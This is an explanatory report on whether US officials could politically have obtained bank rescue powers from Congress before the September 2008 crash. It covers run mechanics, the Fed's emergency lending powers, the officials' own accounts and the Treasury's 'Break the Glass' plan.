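# Whether decisive financial rescue was politically possible before the crash of September 2008

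## What would a rescue have required in 2008, and who could order one?

The financial crisis of 2007 to 2009 was the worst since the Great Depression. It began with losses on American home loans and peaked in September 2008, when the Wall Street firm Lehman Brothers went bankrupt and lenders around the world cut back on lending to one another. On October 3, 2008, Congress passed the Emergency Economic Stabilization Act (EESA), creating the $700 billion Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP). Eleven days later, the Treasury said it would use part of the money to buy shares in banks. That step, along with guarantees and similar measures in other countries, stopped the panic but not the recession.

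Three men led the American response: Henry Paulson, the Treasury secretary; Ben Bernanke, chairman of the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank; and Timothy Geithner, who ran the Fed's New York arm. They and their aides argue that Congress would grant the powers a rescue needed only after a visible crash. Whether an earlier, cheaper rescue could have avoided some of the damage depends on whether they are right. Judging their claim requires knowing what a rescue had to do and who had the authority to do it.

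### How a run works

Banks borrow money that they may have to repay the next day and lend it out for years. If their lenders all want their money back at once, the bank faces a run. Deposit insurance had mostly ended runs by savers in the United States, but investment banks, which are securities firms such as Lehman Brothers, had no insured deposits. They borrowed in the markets, often overnight, through repurchase agreements, or "repos", which are loans for which the borrower hands over securities as collateral.

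A firm with 100 of assets, mostly mortgage securities, and 97 of short-term debt has 3 of capital, which belongs to the owners and absorbs losses before any lender does. These proportions are realistic. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2010), the panel Congress set up to explain the crisis, heard that the investment bank Bear Stearns had assets of 38 times its tangible equity by one measure, or about 2.6 of capital for every 100 of assets.

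One morning, lenders of 30 decide not to renew. The firm's assets have not changed, but it does not keep 30 in cash, so it has to sell securities quickly. If it gets 90 cents on the dollar, it must sell a little over 33 of assets to raise 30. The loss of 3.3 is more than its capital, so the firm is insolvent by evening, and the lenders who left first were right to leave. *Reflections on a Year of Crisis* (Bernanke 2009) treats this as the core of a panic, in which each lender has good reason to leave early even though all of them would do better if everyone stayed.

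A run on repo can also happen gradually. The lender advances a little less than the collateral is worth, and the gap is called the haircut. At a haircut of 3 percent, our firm borrows 97 against its 100 of assets. If nervous lenders raise the haircut to 5 percent, the firm's 3 of capital can support only 60 of assets, so it has to sell the other 40. Those sales push down the price of the same securities held by other firms, whose lenders then raise their haircuts too. Bernanke points out that trouble can spread this way between firms that have no dealings with each other.

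Bear Stearns collapsed in a week. Christopher Cox, chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervised the firm, sent the daily figures to a committee of international bank regulators shortly afterward in *Chairman Cox Letter to Basel Committee in Support of New Guidance* (Cox, 2008). He reported that the firm's pool of cash and easily sold assets was $18.1 billion on Monday, March 10, $11.5 billion on Tuesday, $12.4 billion on Wednesday and $2 billion on Thursday. By then lenders were refusing even high-quality collateral, which the SEC called unprecedented.

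Cox concluded that Bear Stearns failed because of a lack of confidence, not a lack of capital, since its capital ratio never dropped below the 10 percent that regulators called "well capitalized." But his agency supervised the firm, so he had reason to defend its record. The ratio was also lenient. It counted safe-looking assets at only a fraction of their value, so a firm with assets 38 times its equity could pass.

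### Why lending was not enough

A loan helps a firm that is illiquid (short of cash), but it does nothing for one that is insolvent (owes more than it owns).

| Situation | Assets | Debts | Capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any trouble | 100 | 97 | 3 |
| Lenders of 30 leave and the firm sells at 90 cents on the dollar | 66.7 | 67 | −0.3 |
| Lenders of 30 leave and the central bank lends 30 | 100 | 97 | 3 |
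| Asset values fall 4 percent | 96 | 97 | −1 |
| Asset values fall 4 percent and the central bank lends 30 | 96 | 97 | −1 |
| Asset values fall 4 percent and the government buys 5 of new shares | 101 | 97 | 4 |

In the third row, a central bank loan replaces the money from the lenders who left, so the firm sells nothing and its capital survives. In the fifth row, the same loan only replaces one creditor with another. The firm still owes 97 and owns 96, and the remaining lenders can see that. The central bank cannot safely take over the whole debt either, because it would be lending 97 against collateral worth 96.

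To fill the hole in the firm's capital, someone must be willing to bear the loss. The government can buy new shares in the firm (a capital injection, as in the last row) or guarantee its debts. A guarantee doesn't change the firm's own figures, but lenders who know that taxpayers will repay them have no reason to run. Buying the firm's bad assets, the original plan for TARP, is a less direct route. If the government pays the market price, the firm swaps securities for cash of equal value and its capital stays at −1. Swagel (2009), the Treasury's chief economist at the time, concedes in *The Financial Crisis*, a memoir-like paper, that asset purchases add capital only to the extent that the government overpays.

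In practice nobody can tell which row of the table a firm is in. Suppose its securities would fetch 96 in a panic but will pay out 99 to anyone who can wait two years. The firm is insolvent at the first price but only short of cash at the second. Madigan (2009), in *Bagehot's Dictum in Practice*, notes that a central bank in normal times can check a borrower's books and get reliable quotes for its collateral, whereas in a crisis the quotes may not exist and the bank may have to decide overnight. Madigan ran the Fed's monetary affairs division and was defending the Fed's choices, but the difficulty is real.

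Any rescue also creates moral hazard, meaning that firms take more risk if they expect others to bear their losses. The usual safeguard, which goes back to the Victorian banking writer Walter Bagehot, is to lend freely in a panic, but only to sound firms, against good collateral and at a high rate of interest. Capital injections and broad guarantees have fewer such safeguards, because they exist to help firms that may not be sound. Geithner (2019), in *The Early Phases of the Financial Crisis*, describes weighing two dangers throughout 2008: acting too early might prop up firms and house prices that had to fall, and acting too late might let the run grow too strong to stop.

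### Who held which powers in 2007

Congress built the American financial safety net for commercial banks, largely in the 1930s. By 2007, Geithner writes, those banks made up slightly less than half of the financial system. The rest included investment banks, money market funds (which many people treated as bank accounts), the insurer AIG, and the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac.

| Body | What it could do | What it could not do |
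|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve | Lend to banks; lend to others in an emergency, against security; buy government and agency bonds | Put capital into any firm, guarantee the debts of non-banks, or buy corporate bonds |
| Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) | Insure deposits; take over a failing bank; guarantee a banking group's debts in a severe crisis | Do the same for an investment bank or an insurer |
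| SEC | Supervise the five largest investment banks | Lend to them |
| Treasury | Spend what Congress had approved | Spend, lend, guarantee or buy assets without approval from Congress |

The most important missing power was the ability to inject capital. According to Geithner, no part of the government could do this for any firm, bank or non-bank. The Treasury had almost no freedom to use the nation's credit. In his November 2008 speech, *Remarks by Secretary Henry M. Paulson, Jr. at The Ronald Reagan Presidential Library*, Paulson blamed the Anti-Deficiency Act, which forbids officials to commit money that Congress has not approved. This slightly overstated the constraint. On September 19, two weeks before EESA passed, the Treasury announced insurance for money market funds and backed it with the Exchange Stabilization Fund, which Congress had created in 1934 to steady the dollar. Officials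 could therefore sometimes find authority in old laws, but this fund was far too small to recapitalize the banks.

The law also had a gap in how it handled failing firms. The FDIC could run a failing bank, finance it and sell it off in an orderly way, but a failing investment bank had only the ordinary bankruptcy courts. This report later covers whether officials tried to close that gap.

That left the Fed's emergency clause to carry most of the weight between March and October 2008. Section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act allowed the Fed to lend to any individual, partnership or corporation on four conditions:

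- circumstances had to be "unusual and exigent" (exigent means urgent);
- at least five members of the Fed's governing board had to vote for the loan;
- the Fed had to have evidence that the borrower could not get adequate credit from other banking institutions;
- the borrower had to secure the loan to the satisfaction of the regional Federal Reserve bank that made it.

Section 13(3), the most important tool of spring and summer 2008, did not define "unusual and exigent" or "secured to the satisfaction," and in 2008 it did not require the borrower to be solvent. Congress added the clause in July 1932. *The Political Origins of Section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act* (Sastry 2018) concludes from the legislative record that its drafters had in mind ordinary businesses and individuals who could not get loans. Geithner reports that the Fed made 123 loans under the clause, worth $1.5 million,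 in the first four years and then none until 2008. Congress revised the clause in 1991, and the committee report explained that the Fed might need to lend to securities firms in an emergency.

It was still a tool for lending. The Fed had to see a reasonable prospect of getting all its money back, so it could not cover an insolvent firm's shortfall. Geithner says the Fed had some room for judgment about what collateral might be worth over a longer period and how large a safety margin to ask for. In the example above, that is the difference between valuing the securities at 96 and at 99, and it is central to the later dispute over whether the Fed could have saved Lehman Brothers.

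The third condition built some delay into a power the Fed already had. A borrower that can still find credit elsewhere does not qualify, so the Fed had to wait for trouble before lending. Geithner says this made it hard to act as early as would have been ideal, though the Fed interpreted the wording loosely enough to open new lending programs once funding was eroding dangerously.

### How Congress makes a law

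Anything beyond lending needed a new law. A member of Congress has to introduce the bill, even when the Treasury has drafted it. The House of Representatives and the Senate must then pass it in identical words. The House decides by simple majority, and its leaders largely control what comes to a vote. In the Senate, a minority can hold up most bills unless 60 of the 100 members agree to end debate. The president then signs or vetoes the bill, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber. Committees usually spend months on a bill before it reaches a vote, but leaders who agree can skip most of the steps and finish in days.

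The president and Congress had reasons not to agree in 2008. George W. Bush was a Republican, and Democrats had controlled both chambers since January 2007. Swagel writes that distrust between the administration and Congress made 2007 a poor year for economic legislation. The presidency, the whole House and a third of the Senate were up for election on November 4, 2008. Geithner contrasts divided government with parliamentary systems, where the government normally has a majority in the legislature and can pass emergency laws more easily. Congress still passed a stimulus package quickly in February 2008, which Swagel attributes to Democratic leaders wanting to show that they could govern.

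### From August 2007 to October 2008

The dates below come from Sastry's list of Fed loans, the speeches by Bernanke and Paulson, and, for Northern Rock, McGraw Hill's *Time line of the financial crisis*.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 9, 2007 | The French bank BNP Paribas freezes three funds that hold mortgage assets; money markets seize up |
| September 14–17, 2007 | The Bank of England supports the lender Northern Rock, savers run on it, and the British government guarantees its deposits |
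| February 13, 2008 | Congress enacts the stimulus package |
| March 11–16, 2008 | The Fed invokes Section 13(3) and lends to keep Bear Stearns alive until JPMorgan Chase agrees to buy it |
| July 30, 2008 | The Housing and Economic Recovery Act (HERA) lets the Treasury support Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac |
| September 7, 2008 | The government takes control of both companies |
| September 15, 2008 | Lehman Brothers files for bankruptcy |
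| September 16, 2008 | The Fed offers AIG up to $85 billion; a large money market fund reports losses, and investors flee such funds |
| September 18, 2008 | Paulson and Bernanke ask congressional leaders for emergency powers |
| September 29, 2008 | The House rejects the rescue bill |
| October 3, 2008 | The House passes a revised bill, and EESA becomes law |
| October 14, 2008 | The Treasury announces capital injections, and the FDIC guarantees new bank debt |

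Congress took fifteen days to turn the request into law. Paulson puts stock market losses during the two weeks of debate at slightly more than $2 trillion, but European banks were also failing then, and no one can say how much of the loss a faster vote would have prevented.

The other interval is the six months between Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers. By mid-March 2008 officials had watched a run destroy an investment bank and knew that they could lend but not inject capital. Geithner calls the late spring and summer the time when the gap between ends and means was widest. Yet the danger was less obvious then than it seems now. Bernanke recalls that in late August 2008 most market measures of default risk were below their earlier peaks, so a Treasury secretary who asked Congress for $700 billion that month would have had little market data to support the request.

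### Three obstacles

Saying that a rescue "was not possible" can mean several things, and writers on 2008 easily shift from one meaning to another. Officials may have had no legal power to act, Congress may have lacked the votes to grant that power, or officials may not have wanted it, or not enough to ask for it.

The lack of legal power is the easiest obstacle to check, since one can read the statutes. It is fairly clear that officials had no power to inject capital, which explains why they could not act on their own. It does not explain why Congress, which changed the law for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in July 2008, had not also authorized capital injections before the crash.

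Whether Congress would have voted for a rescue before the crash is harder to judge, because it voted on bank rescue powers only afterward. The evidence from the preceding months consists of officials' predictions, members' statements and votes on related bills. Geithner mentions that the Fed's lending, by keeping firms liquid, might hide how bad things were and so make it harder for politicians to see the need for more. Some of his colleagues at the Fed wanted to hold back partly for that reason. The reluctance in Congress therefore depended partly on what officials did and said in public.

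Swagel mainly blames law and politics for limiting what officials did, but also lists "self-imposed hurdles," including chronic disorganization in the Treasury and strained relations with the White House. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission went further in its 2011 report, writing that where regulators lacked authority, "they could have sought it." It was referring more to regulation in the years before the crisis than to rescue powers in 2008, and it acknowledged that the political climate constrained regulators. Officials also had defensible reasons to hold back, chiefly concern about moral hazard.

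The officials' argument is hard to assess because a shortage of votes and a failure to ask can look the same from outside. An official who expects Congress to refuse does not ask, so no refusal is recorded. That expectation may be sound, but someone who had not much wanted to ask would claim it afterward too. Evidence from before the crash can separate the two cases by showing what officials wrote down, what they requested, and what Congress did when a request came.

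## What exactly do the officials say about Congress?

The officials say Congress would have turned down a bank rescue before September 2008, and they give reasons for this prediction. None of them reports that Congress actually turned one down.

Swagel gave the earliest and plainest account, writing in the months after he left the Treasury in January 2009. He and his colleagues had listed their rescue options by March 2008 and thought Congress was unlikely to approve any of them. He writes that legislation would be possible only when Paulson and Bernanke could attest that the crisis was "at the doorstep," and that by then it might be too late to prevent it.

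With what his colleagues added later, the argument comes to four claims:

1. Members of Congress will not vote for an unpopular rescue while the harm it would prevent is invisible.
2. Congress would not create a rescue fund and leave it idle, so the Treasury would have to start using it at once.
3. Asking for rescue powers and failing to get them could itself start the panic.
4. A request therefore succeeds only when the crisis is at the doorstep, which may be too late.

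### Why members would say no

In a joint interview the three principals gave to the radio program Marketplace in March 2018, Geithner said the country had gone 75 years without a major financial panic, so almost nobody remembered what one does. Letting reckless lenders fail seems fair, he said, and a rational politician looks at a rescue and decides, "I can't vote for that." Paulson added that nobody gets credit for preventing a crisis the public never sees. A member of Congress who votes for an early rescue therefore takes the blame for bailing out banks, even if the rescue works.

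Swagel calls it "unimaginable" that Congress would have given the Treasury secretary a $500 billion fund in the spring of 2008, when the economy was still growing and the tax rebates from the February stimulus only began to reach households in late April. Members would not have found agreement among experts either. Bernanke recalled in the interview that economists differed widely before Lehman on how much a financial collapse would hurt the wider economy. He was among the more worried, and he still underestimated the damage.

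This is probably the soundest part of the argument, but it describes a tendency, not a fixed rule. In July 2008 Congress gave the Treasury power to support Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, and Paulson himself counts this as help that arrived "before there was disaster." Both companies' shares were already falling, and IndyMac, a large California lender, had just failed. The trouble was visible by then, but it was much less severe than a crash.

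### Could a fund sit unused?

Swagel thought it "doubly unimaginable" that Congress would create the fund without the Treasury using it immediately. Presumably, members who had accepted that there was an emergency would want to know why the money was sitting unused. Banks might also stop looking for private capital if they expected the government to pay more.

In July 2008, Paulson asked Congress for a standby power to rescue Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. He argued that if people know you have a bazooka, you may never have to take it out. Congress granted the power, and pressure from investors forced him to use it less than six weeks after it became law. Congress was therefore willing to authorize a rescue before the crash, at least for two companies with government charters.

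### The fear of a refused request

The argument depends on the danger of being turned down to explain why nobody made a request. Members' reluctance explains only why a request would have failed. If a refusal had been harmless, officials could have asked in April, lost, and asked again in June.

Jester, Nason and Norton (2018), three of Paulson's aides, recall in *Bank Capital, Phase 1* a concern at the Treasury that an unsuccessful request to Congress "might just precipitate the market collapse we were trying to prevent." Paulson told Marketplace that the worst thing they could have done was go to Congress, scream that there was a national emergency, and not get the powers.

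Economists would call this a signalling problem. Lenders cannot see inside the banks, but they assume the Treasury secretary knows more than they do, so they treat the request itself as news. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that lenders put the chance of deep trouble in the banking system at 10 percent. They think the Treasury would ask for an emergency fund 80 percent of the time if the trouble were real, and 5 percent of the time if it were not. Once the Treasury asks, by Bayes' rule, the chance of deep trouble rises to 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.045), or 64 percent. If Congress grants the money, lenders can relax, because the fund protects them whether or not the trouble is real. If Congress refuses, lenders are more worried than before and still unprotected, so each has a reason to withdraw its money before the others do.

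Suppose the Treasury makes a more routine request, such as for a permanent procedure for winding down any large financial firm that fails. It might do so 30 percent of the time when banks are in trouble and 25 percent of the time when they are fine. By the same calculation, lenders who see the request would put the chance that banks are in trouble at about 12 percent, hardly more than they believed already. So the fear of refusal, though a strong reason not to ask publicly for money for weak firms, is a weak reason not to propose general reform. The Treasury did publish a long-term plan for reorganizing financial regulation on March 31, 2008, two weeks after Bear Stearns collapsed. Swagel describes the months that followed as relatively quiet.

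Paulson told Marketplace that after the Bear Stearns rescue, he and Bernanke went to see Barney Frank, the Democrat who chaired the House Financial Services Committee, and said they needed emergency powers to deal with a failing investment bank. By Paulson's account, Frank replied that they would have to come to Congress and yell that Lehman would otherwise fail and cause a disaster, and that even this might not be enough. Paulson says that if they had done so, Lehman would have failed the next day.

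If that is right, the general reform could not pass without the specific warning, and the facts that would have persuaded Congress would also have set off the run. This is the best version of the argument, but it rests on the recollection of one conversation, although Paulson says Frank remembers the meeting the same way.

The law professor Jeffrey Gordon and a co-author, who were outside the officials' circle, make a similar point in an article proposing a standby rescue fund. They write that seeking legislation in the middle of a crisis can be destabilizing even if it succeeds and catastrophic if it fails. This supports the officials' reasoning, but it isn't evidence of how Congress would have voted in 2008.

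The weight this fear deserved also depends on how likely a crash was anyway. Suppose a refusal causes a crash nine times out of ten and an approval prevents it.

| Chance of a crash if officials never ask | Chance of a yes needed to make asking worthwhile |
|---|---|
| 30 percent | More than 67 percent |
| 50 percent | More than 44 percent |
| 80 percent | More than 11 percent |

This leaves out the option of waiting and asking later, which favors delay, and the damage that builds up in the meantime, which favors asking sooner. Still, officials had less reason to keep quiet the more clearly they saw the crash coming. Their silence in the spring makes most sense if they thought the worst might not happen. Swagel describes roughly that outlook, reporting that things seemed to be improving for several months in the second quarter and that the Treasury expected housing to stop dragging down growth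 by the end of the year.

### Where the versions differ

Bernanke makes the strongest claim. In a passage from his memoir quoted in Kiplinger's *Bernanke's Ultimate Legacy*, he writes that Congress "would never have acted" without the failure of some large firm and the damage that came with it. By his account no warning would have been enough, whereas Swagel requires only that officials be able to point to an imminent crisis.

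Geithner's memoir, *Stress Test*, spreads the responsibility more widely. Gorton (2015), reviewing the book in *Stress for Success*, quotes Geithner saying that things "had to get a lot worse" before Congress would consider giving officials more authority. But Gorton also quotes a later passage in which Geithner says that only Lehman's failure and the looming collapse of AIG convinced President Bush and Paulson to ask Congress for the means to repair the whole system. This complicates the officials' argument, because if Bush and Paulson needed a disaster before they would ask, Congress's reluctance only partly explains why no request came earlier.

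Paulson told Marketplace that officials knew "quite early on" that they wanted more powers, but he did not think any of them believed they could have had them sooner. He said that even if he had been omniscient, he could not have handled the big things much better. He also views divided government more favorably than Geithner does, who regards the separation of president and Congress as a handicap in emergencies. At the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ten Years On*, a 2018 panel with all three men, Paulson said divided government had helped because Democrats felt a strong responsibility to govern.

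*Firefighting*, the joint book by Bernanke, Geithner and Paulson (2019), is the mildest of the accounts. The three officials complain that they had to lobby politicians for better equipment while the fire was already burning, but they credit the leaders of both parties with coming together "when it counted." They also stress how hard it is to tell early on whether a crisis is a brush fire or something much worse, a problem that a more willing Congress would not have solved.

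### Limits on what officials could ask for

Swagel also claims that politics limited what kind of power the Treasury could request, as well as when. Critics said in September 2008 that the government should put capital into banks instead of buying their bad assets. Swagel answers that Congress "would never have approved" such a proposal. He argues that House Republicans would have balked at letting the government buy a large part of the banking system, and that Democrats would not have voted for such an unpopular bill without enough Republicans to share the blame.

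Paulson partly agrees. He told Marketplace that he sincerely believed in asset purchases at the time, and that if he hadn't, he was not sure Congress would have passed TARP. But his own views were part of the obstacle. According to Jester and colleagues, he opposed almost anything that looked like nationalization. He also worried that talk of government ownership would frighten investors, who had just seen the government take rights to about 80 percent of AIG and of the two mortgage companies. His aides say buying bank shares was "anathema" to their own policy views too. It is hard to know how much of the obstacle was Congress and how much was the Treasury.

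The law Congress passed was also broader than the request. Besides mortgage assets, it let the secretary buy "any other financial instrument" if, after consulting the Fed chairman, he judged it necessary for financial stability. The Treasury used that clause to buy bank shares within two weeks. Jester and his colleagues had doubts about relying on asset purchases and thought it important to get broad authority.

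Something similar had happened in July. Paulson says there was "no way" Congress would have agreed to nationalize Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac if he had asked, although he did not then expect to need that. Since he could not ask for unlimited powers, he asked for "unspecified" ones. Both episodes suggest that Congress would grant powers that officials could not safely request explicitly. They fit Swagel's claim about open requests for capital, but they weaken any suggestion that Congress would have refused the power itself.

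### Objections

These officials may be defending themselves, because if Congress would have refused, nobody at the Treasury or the Fed has to explain why they did not ask. Swagel admits that readers will see his paper as defensive, "if not outright self-serving." The officials' accounts are also not independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would otherwise be. Bernanke and Paulson commented on drafts of Geithner's 2019 essay, the three men wrote a book together, and Paulson's aides wrote their chapter for a project subtitled *What We Did and Why We Did It*.

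Some of what the officials say does go against their interest. Geithner's remark about Bush and Paulson is one example. Bernanke also said at the Council on Foreign Relations that he regretted not understanding the danger well before the crisis. He was not sure that understanding it would have prevented the crisis, but he thought officials could have explained it better and "gotten ahead on some things."

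In a third example, The Independent's *Bernanke: Fed could do nothing to save Lehman* reports that Bernanke admitted to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that he had been less than straightforward with Congress in the days after Lehman failed. He had feared that disclosing the limits of the Fed's power would make the panic worse. This is good evidence that officials feared alarming markets and that this fear affected what they said. It is also a reason to be careful with their public statements, including later ones.

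A more damaging objection is that nobody put the question to Congress. Geithner states flatly that Congress "was not prepared to act" on further powers over the summer of 2008. His footnote cites Frank telling Paulson that there was "resistance within our caucuses," but Frank said this in September about a different bill, TARP, which was then being drafted. The officials can reasonably reply that they did sound out Frank, and that asking informally is how to test Congress without alarming the markets. But a committee chairman's guess about a bill that nobody has introduced is not the same as a refusal by Congress.

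The silence also has rival explanations. One is that Paulson did not want to be known as "Mr. Bailout," as he said on a call four days before Lehman's bankruptcy, according to Geithner's memoir (cited in Fortune 2015). Another is that officials did not understand what was happening. Gorton, who presented a paper called "The Panic of 2007" at the Fed's Jackson Hole conference in August 2008, asks why it took the Fed and the Treasury so long to see that the trouble was systemic. Congress may still have been reluctant, but under either explanation officials might not have asked even if it had been willing.

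Other critics see the argument as a plea for power without supervision. A 2019 review of *Firefighting* on the economics blog Marginal Revolution interprets the book as a case for discretion and technocracy over rules and democracy. The New Republic accuses the officials of stretching old laws to their limit and using new ones in ways that defied Congress's intent. Ryan Cooper is harsher in The Week's *The quiet authoritarianism of the bank bailout*, accusing the three of wanting "quiet authoritarian power" to protect financial elites from the consequences of their misdeeds.

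The three want their successors to have wider standing powers, and a gloomy view of Congress helps that case, though the view may still be right. Cooper argues, more usefully, that the public might have accepted aggressive action if it had come with strong help for the middle and working classes. If so, Congress was unwilling to pass the rescue officials had in mind but might have passed a different one. Swagel's evidence weighs against this, since he found little support in Congress for helping homeowners who looked irresponsible. Still, there was some support, because the July law authorized $300 billion for a program to help struggling homeowners.

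### What would settle it

The officials' recollections cannot settle whether a decisive rescue was politically possible before the crash, because both sides can explain them. The table lists other evidence that would bear on each claim.

| Claim | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Members will not back an unpopular rescue while harm is invisible | Leaders rejecting specific proposals in spring or summer 2008 because they saw no emergency | Congress granting costly, unpopular support before a crash |
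| Congress would not leave a fund idle | Members refusing standby money unless the Treasury planned to spend it | A standby power that Congress granted and officials did not have to use |
| A refused request could start the panic | Lenders pulling back on news of a request or a lost vote, by more than other bad news that day explains | Requests that stalled in public while banks went on borrowing normally |
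| A request succeeds only at the doorstep | Members changing their votes because markets or local conditions got worse | Members changing their votes because leaders altered the bill or worked harder for it |
| Congress would not openly approve capital injections | Members objecting to share purchases, or drafters hiding the power from them | Members proposing share purchases themselves, or voting for the bill knowing that it allowed them |

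## What rescue plans did the Treasury have before Lehman failed, and why did it not use them?

The Treasury wrote its main rescue plan, "Break the Glass: Bank Recapitalization Plan," in March and April 2008, about five months before Lehman Brothers failed. The plan covered the main measures that the government turned to in the fall, including buying bank shares, but nobody sent it to Congress.

### How the Treasury came to write it

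The Treasury's earlier efforts used no public money. Paulson pressed banks to raise capital, and Jester and colleagues report that financial firms raised more than $83 billion of equity in the second half of 2007. When he urged other large firms to do the same, most resisted, because new shares would dilute existing owners and might make the firms look weak. The Treasury also tried to get Citigroup, Bank of America and JPMorgan Chase to set up a joint fund of $75 billion or more. This fund would have bought mortgage securities from the funds that banks kept off their balance sheets, and held them until markets calmed. The banks could not agree on prices, and the joint fund never opened. Swagel adds that such a pause does little good if banks lack capital, as they did.

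In February 2008 Paulson asked his staff to work with the Fed on stronger options. Neel Kashkari, a senior adviser to Paulson, and Swagel wrote the memo. They started with the idea of buying banks' bad assets, which people in the markets kept recommending to the Treasury. Some of those people presumably had such assets to sell. The collapse of Bear Stearns in March made the work more urgent, and Kashkari and Swagel wrote more than a dozen versions as they discussed the memo within the Treasury and with the Fed in Washington and New York.

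McCormick (2023) recounts in *Break the Glass* that Paulson took them to Bernanke's office in April to present the paper. She quotes Kashkari, who later described it as ten pages long, with six or eight ideas: "No details, just concepts." Swagel and Paulson's other aides count four main options.

### Four ways to raise bank capital

Suppose a bank has 97 of debt and 100 of assets, including mortgage securities recorded in its accounts at 20 (their carrying value). On paper it has 3 of capital. Its lenders correctly think the securities will pay out only 16, which would leave the bank with capital of −1.

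The government could buy the securities. What that does for the bank depends on the price.

| Price the government pays | Bank's recorded capital after the sale | Eventual loss to taxpayers |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | −1 | 0 |
| 18 | 1 | 2 |
| 20 | 3 | 4 |
| 22 | 5 | 6 |

Recorded capital rises above 3 only if the government pays more than 20. At 18, the taxpayer gives the bank 2, but the bank's recorded capital falls because the sale forces it to record part of a loss it had not yet recognized. This is why Jester and his colleagues write that purchases can add much capital directly only at a meaningful premium over carrying value. If the bank had already written the securities down to 16, any price above 16 would add capital.

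The Treasury could also have insured the securities against loss. Suppose it charges the bank 1 to cover any shortfall below 20. The bank ends up with 2 of capital, while the Treasury collects 1 and later pays out 4. Both are where they would be if the government had bought the securities for 19. Swagel points out that charging too little for insurance is like paying too much for assets. He thinks insurance is politically easier, because the subsidy is harder to see. After the Bear Stearns rescue, politicians took some time to realize that the Fed had taken on the risk of losses on $29 billion of doubtful assets. The cost of insurance might therefore have alarmed Congress less, although this option also needed a law.

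Buying new shares adds capital directly, so if the Treasury pays 5 for them, the bank's capital rises by 5. Nobody has to price each security, but the Treasury does have to decide how large a stake its 5 should buy.

The remaining option was to refinance the mortgages of homeowners who were likely to default. Each homeowner would pay off the old mortgage with a new, more affordable one guaranteed by the government. The investors holding the old mortgage would be paid, and the government would bear the risk of a later default. Enough refinancing would raise the value of the securities built from such mortgages, and so the capital of the banks that held them. But the process would be slow because each loan had to be refinanced separately, and if a house had lost value, the old lender might have to accept less than the full debt, which lenders were reluctant to do. The refinancing program that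 Congress created in July 2008 had reached few borrowers by the middle of 2009.

In October 2007 Treasury staff developed another housing plan, which would have subsidized mortgage interest rates for struggling borrowers. Such help had little support in Congress, so the plan went unused until the Obama administration introduced a refined version in March 2009.

### Would $500 billion have been enough?

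Kashkari and Swagel envisaged a $500 billion fund. They were thinking of estimates, such as one by the economist David Greenlaw and others, that American financial institutions would lose $250 billion on mortgage securities. The fund would have been twice that amount, but whether it was generous would have depended on how the Treasury spent it.

If the Treasury spent the whole $500 billion fund on securities at 10 percent above carrying value, it would get securities carried at about $455 billion, and the banks would gain about $45 billion in capital. To add $250 billion of capital this way, the Treasury would have to pay double the carrying value. Buying $250 billion of bank shares would add the same amount of capital and leave half the fund unspent.

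Swagel says the idea was to combine asset purchases, capital injections and private fundraising to roughly offset the losses. In a hypothetical split, $200 billion of shares and $300 billion of purchases at the same 10 percent premium would add about $227 billion. Private investors would have to supply the other $23 billion, much less than they had put in during late 2007.

Asset purchases have a second benefit that these figures leave out. A bank that swaps risky securities for cash needs less capital. Suppose a bank has $8 of capital and $100 of risky assets, a ratio of 8 percent. If it sells $20 of those assets at carrying value, the ratio rises to 10 percent. But buying $2 of new shares in the bank would raise the ratio just as much, at a tenth of the outlay. Jester and colleagues write that a dollar invested in a bank can support between $8 and $12 of loans, while a dollar spent on assets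 buys a dollar of assets.

Paulson still preferred purchases. His favorite version would have spent the $500 billion on mortgage-related assets and hired private managers to manage them. He believed that announcing a large buyer would by itself raise prices and let banks mark up the assets they still held. In October, officials estimated that banks had $2 trillion of distressed assets. If banks carried all of these at market prices, a 5 percent rise would add $100 billion of capital, including gains on securities the Treasury never bought. But a 5 percent fall would erase as much, and Paulson's aides came to worry that auctions might set prices lower than investors had assumed.

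While the September bill was before Congress, Peter Orszag, director of the nonpartisan Congressional Budget Office, warned in testimony that the more the government overpaid for securities, the more the program would become a subsidy to particular firms (Orszag 2008). He said this was unlikely to be an efficient way to deal with insolvency. He was right about the arithmetic. Paulson's plan made most sense if the securities were worth much more than their panic prices, because the government could then pay above the market price without losing money.

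### Geithner's June proposal

In June 2008 Paulson gathered senior economic officials and asked what emergency powers the government might want. Geithner proposed asking Congress to let the president guarantee all the debt in the banking system. HuffPost reported this based on accounts from two people at the meeting, including Michele Smith, then an assistant Treasury secretary.

*Chronicles of Geithner, Volume XI* (Leonard, 2009) quotes the New York Times report that first described the proposal. Colleagues protested that it was politically untenable because it could leave taxpayers liable for trillions of dollars, and it was quickly dropped. John Dugan, who supervised national banks as comptroller of the currency and heard about the proposal afterward, said people thought it was "kind of out there." Geithner told the Times that he did not remember a serious discussion of it.

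The officials predicted that Congress would refuse and dropped the idea, but nobody in this account reports asking a member of Congress. They could also have objected to the proposal itself, since guaranteeing every bank's debt creates a lot of moral hazard. Leonard complains that the proposal apparently gave the government no control over the banks whose debts it would cover, which he calls "the worst of all worlds."

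In October the government did a good part of this without a new law. Davison describes in *The Temporary Liquidity Guarantee Program* how the FDIC and the Fed's board invoked the systemic risk exception, a clause in existing banking law that loosens the limits on FDIC help when a failure would endanger the wider system. The FDIC used it to guarantee new debt issued by banks and their parent companies. Geithner's idea was broader, since it would have covered old debt too. Officials probably could not have used the exception in June, before a severe crisis was evident, and it did not cover investment banks. (By October the last two large ones, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, had converted to bank holding companies.) Still, those discussing the idea in June seem to have treated it as a question for Congress, though it was partly a question of how far the FDIC could stretch its own powers.

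### Why nothing went to Congress

The reasons officials give most often are that Congress would have refused the money and that a refused request would have caused the panic it was meant to prevent. Their forecast about Congress is believable for April 2008, because a $500 billion bank fund would have been more than three times the size of the stimulus Congress had just passed.

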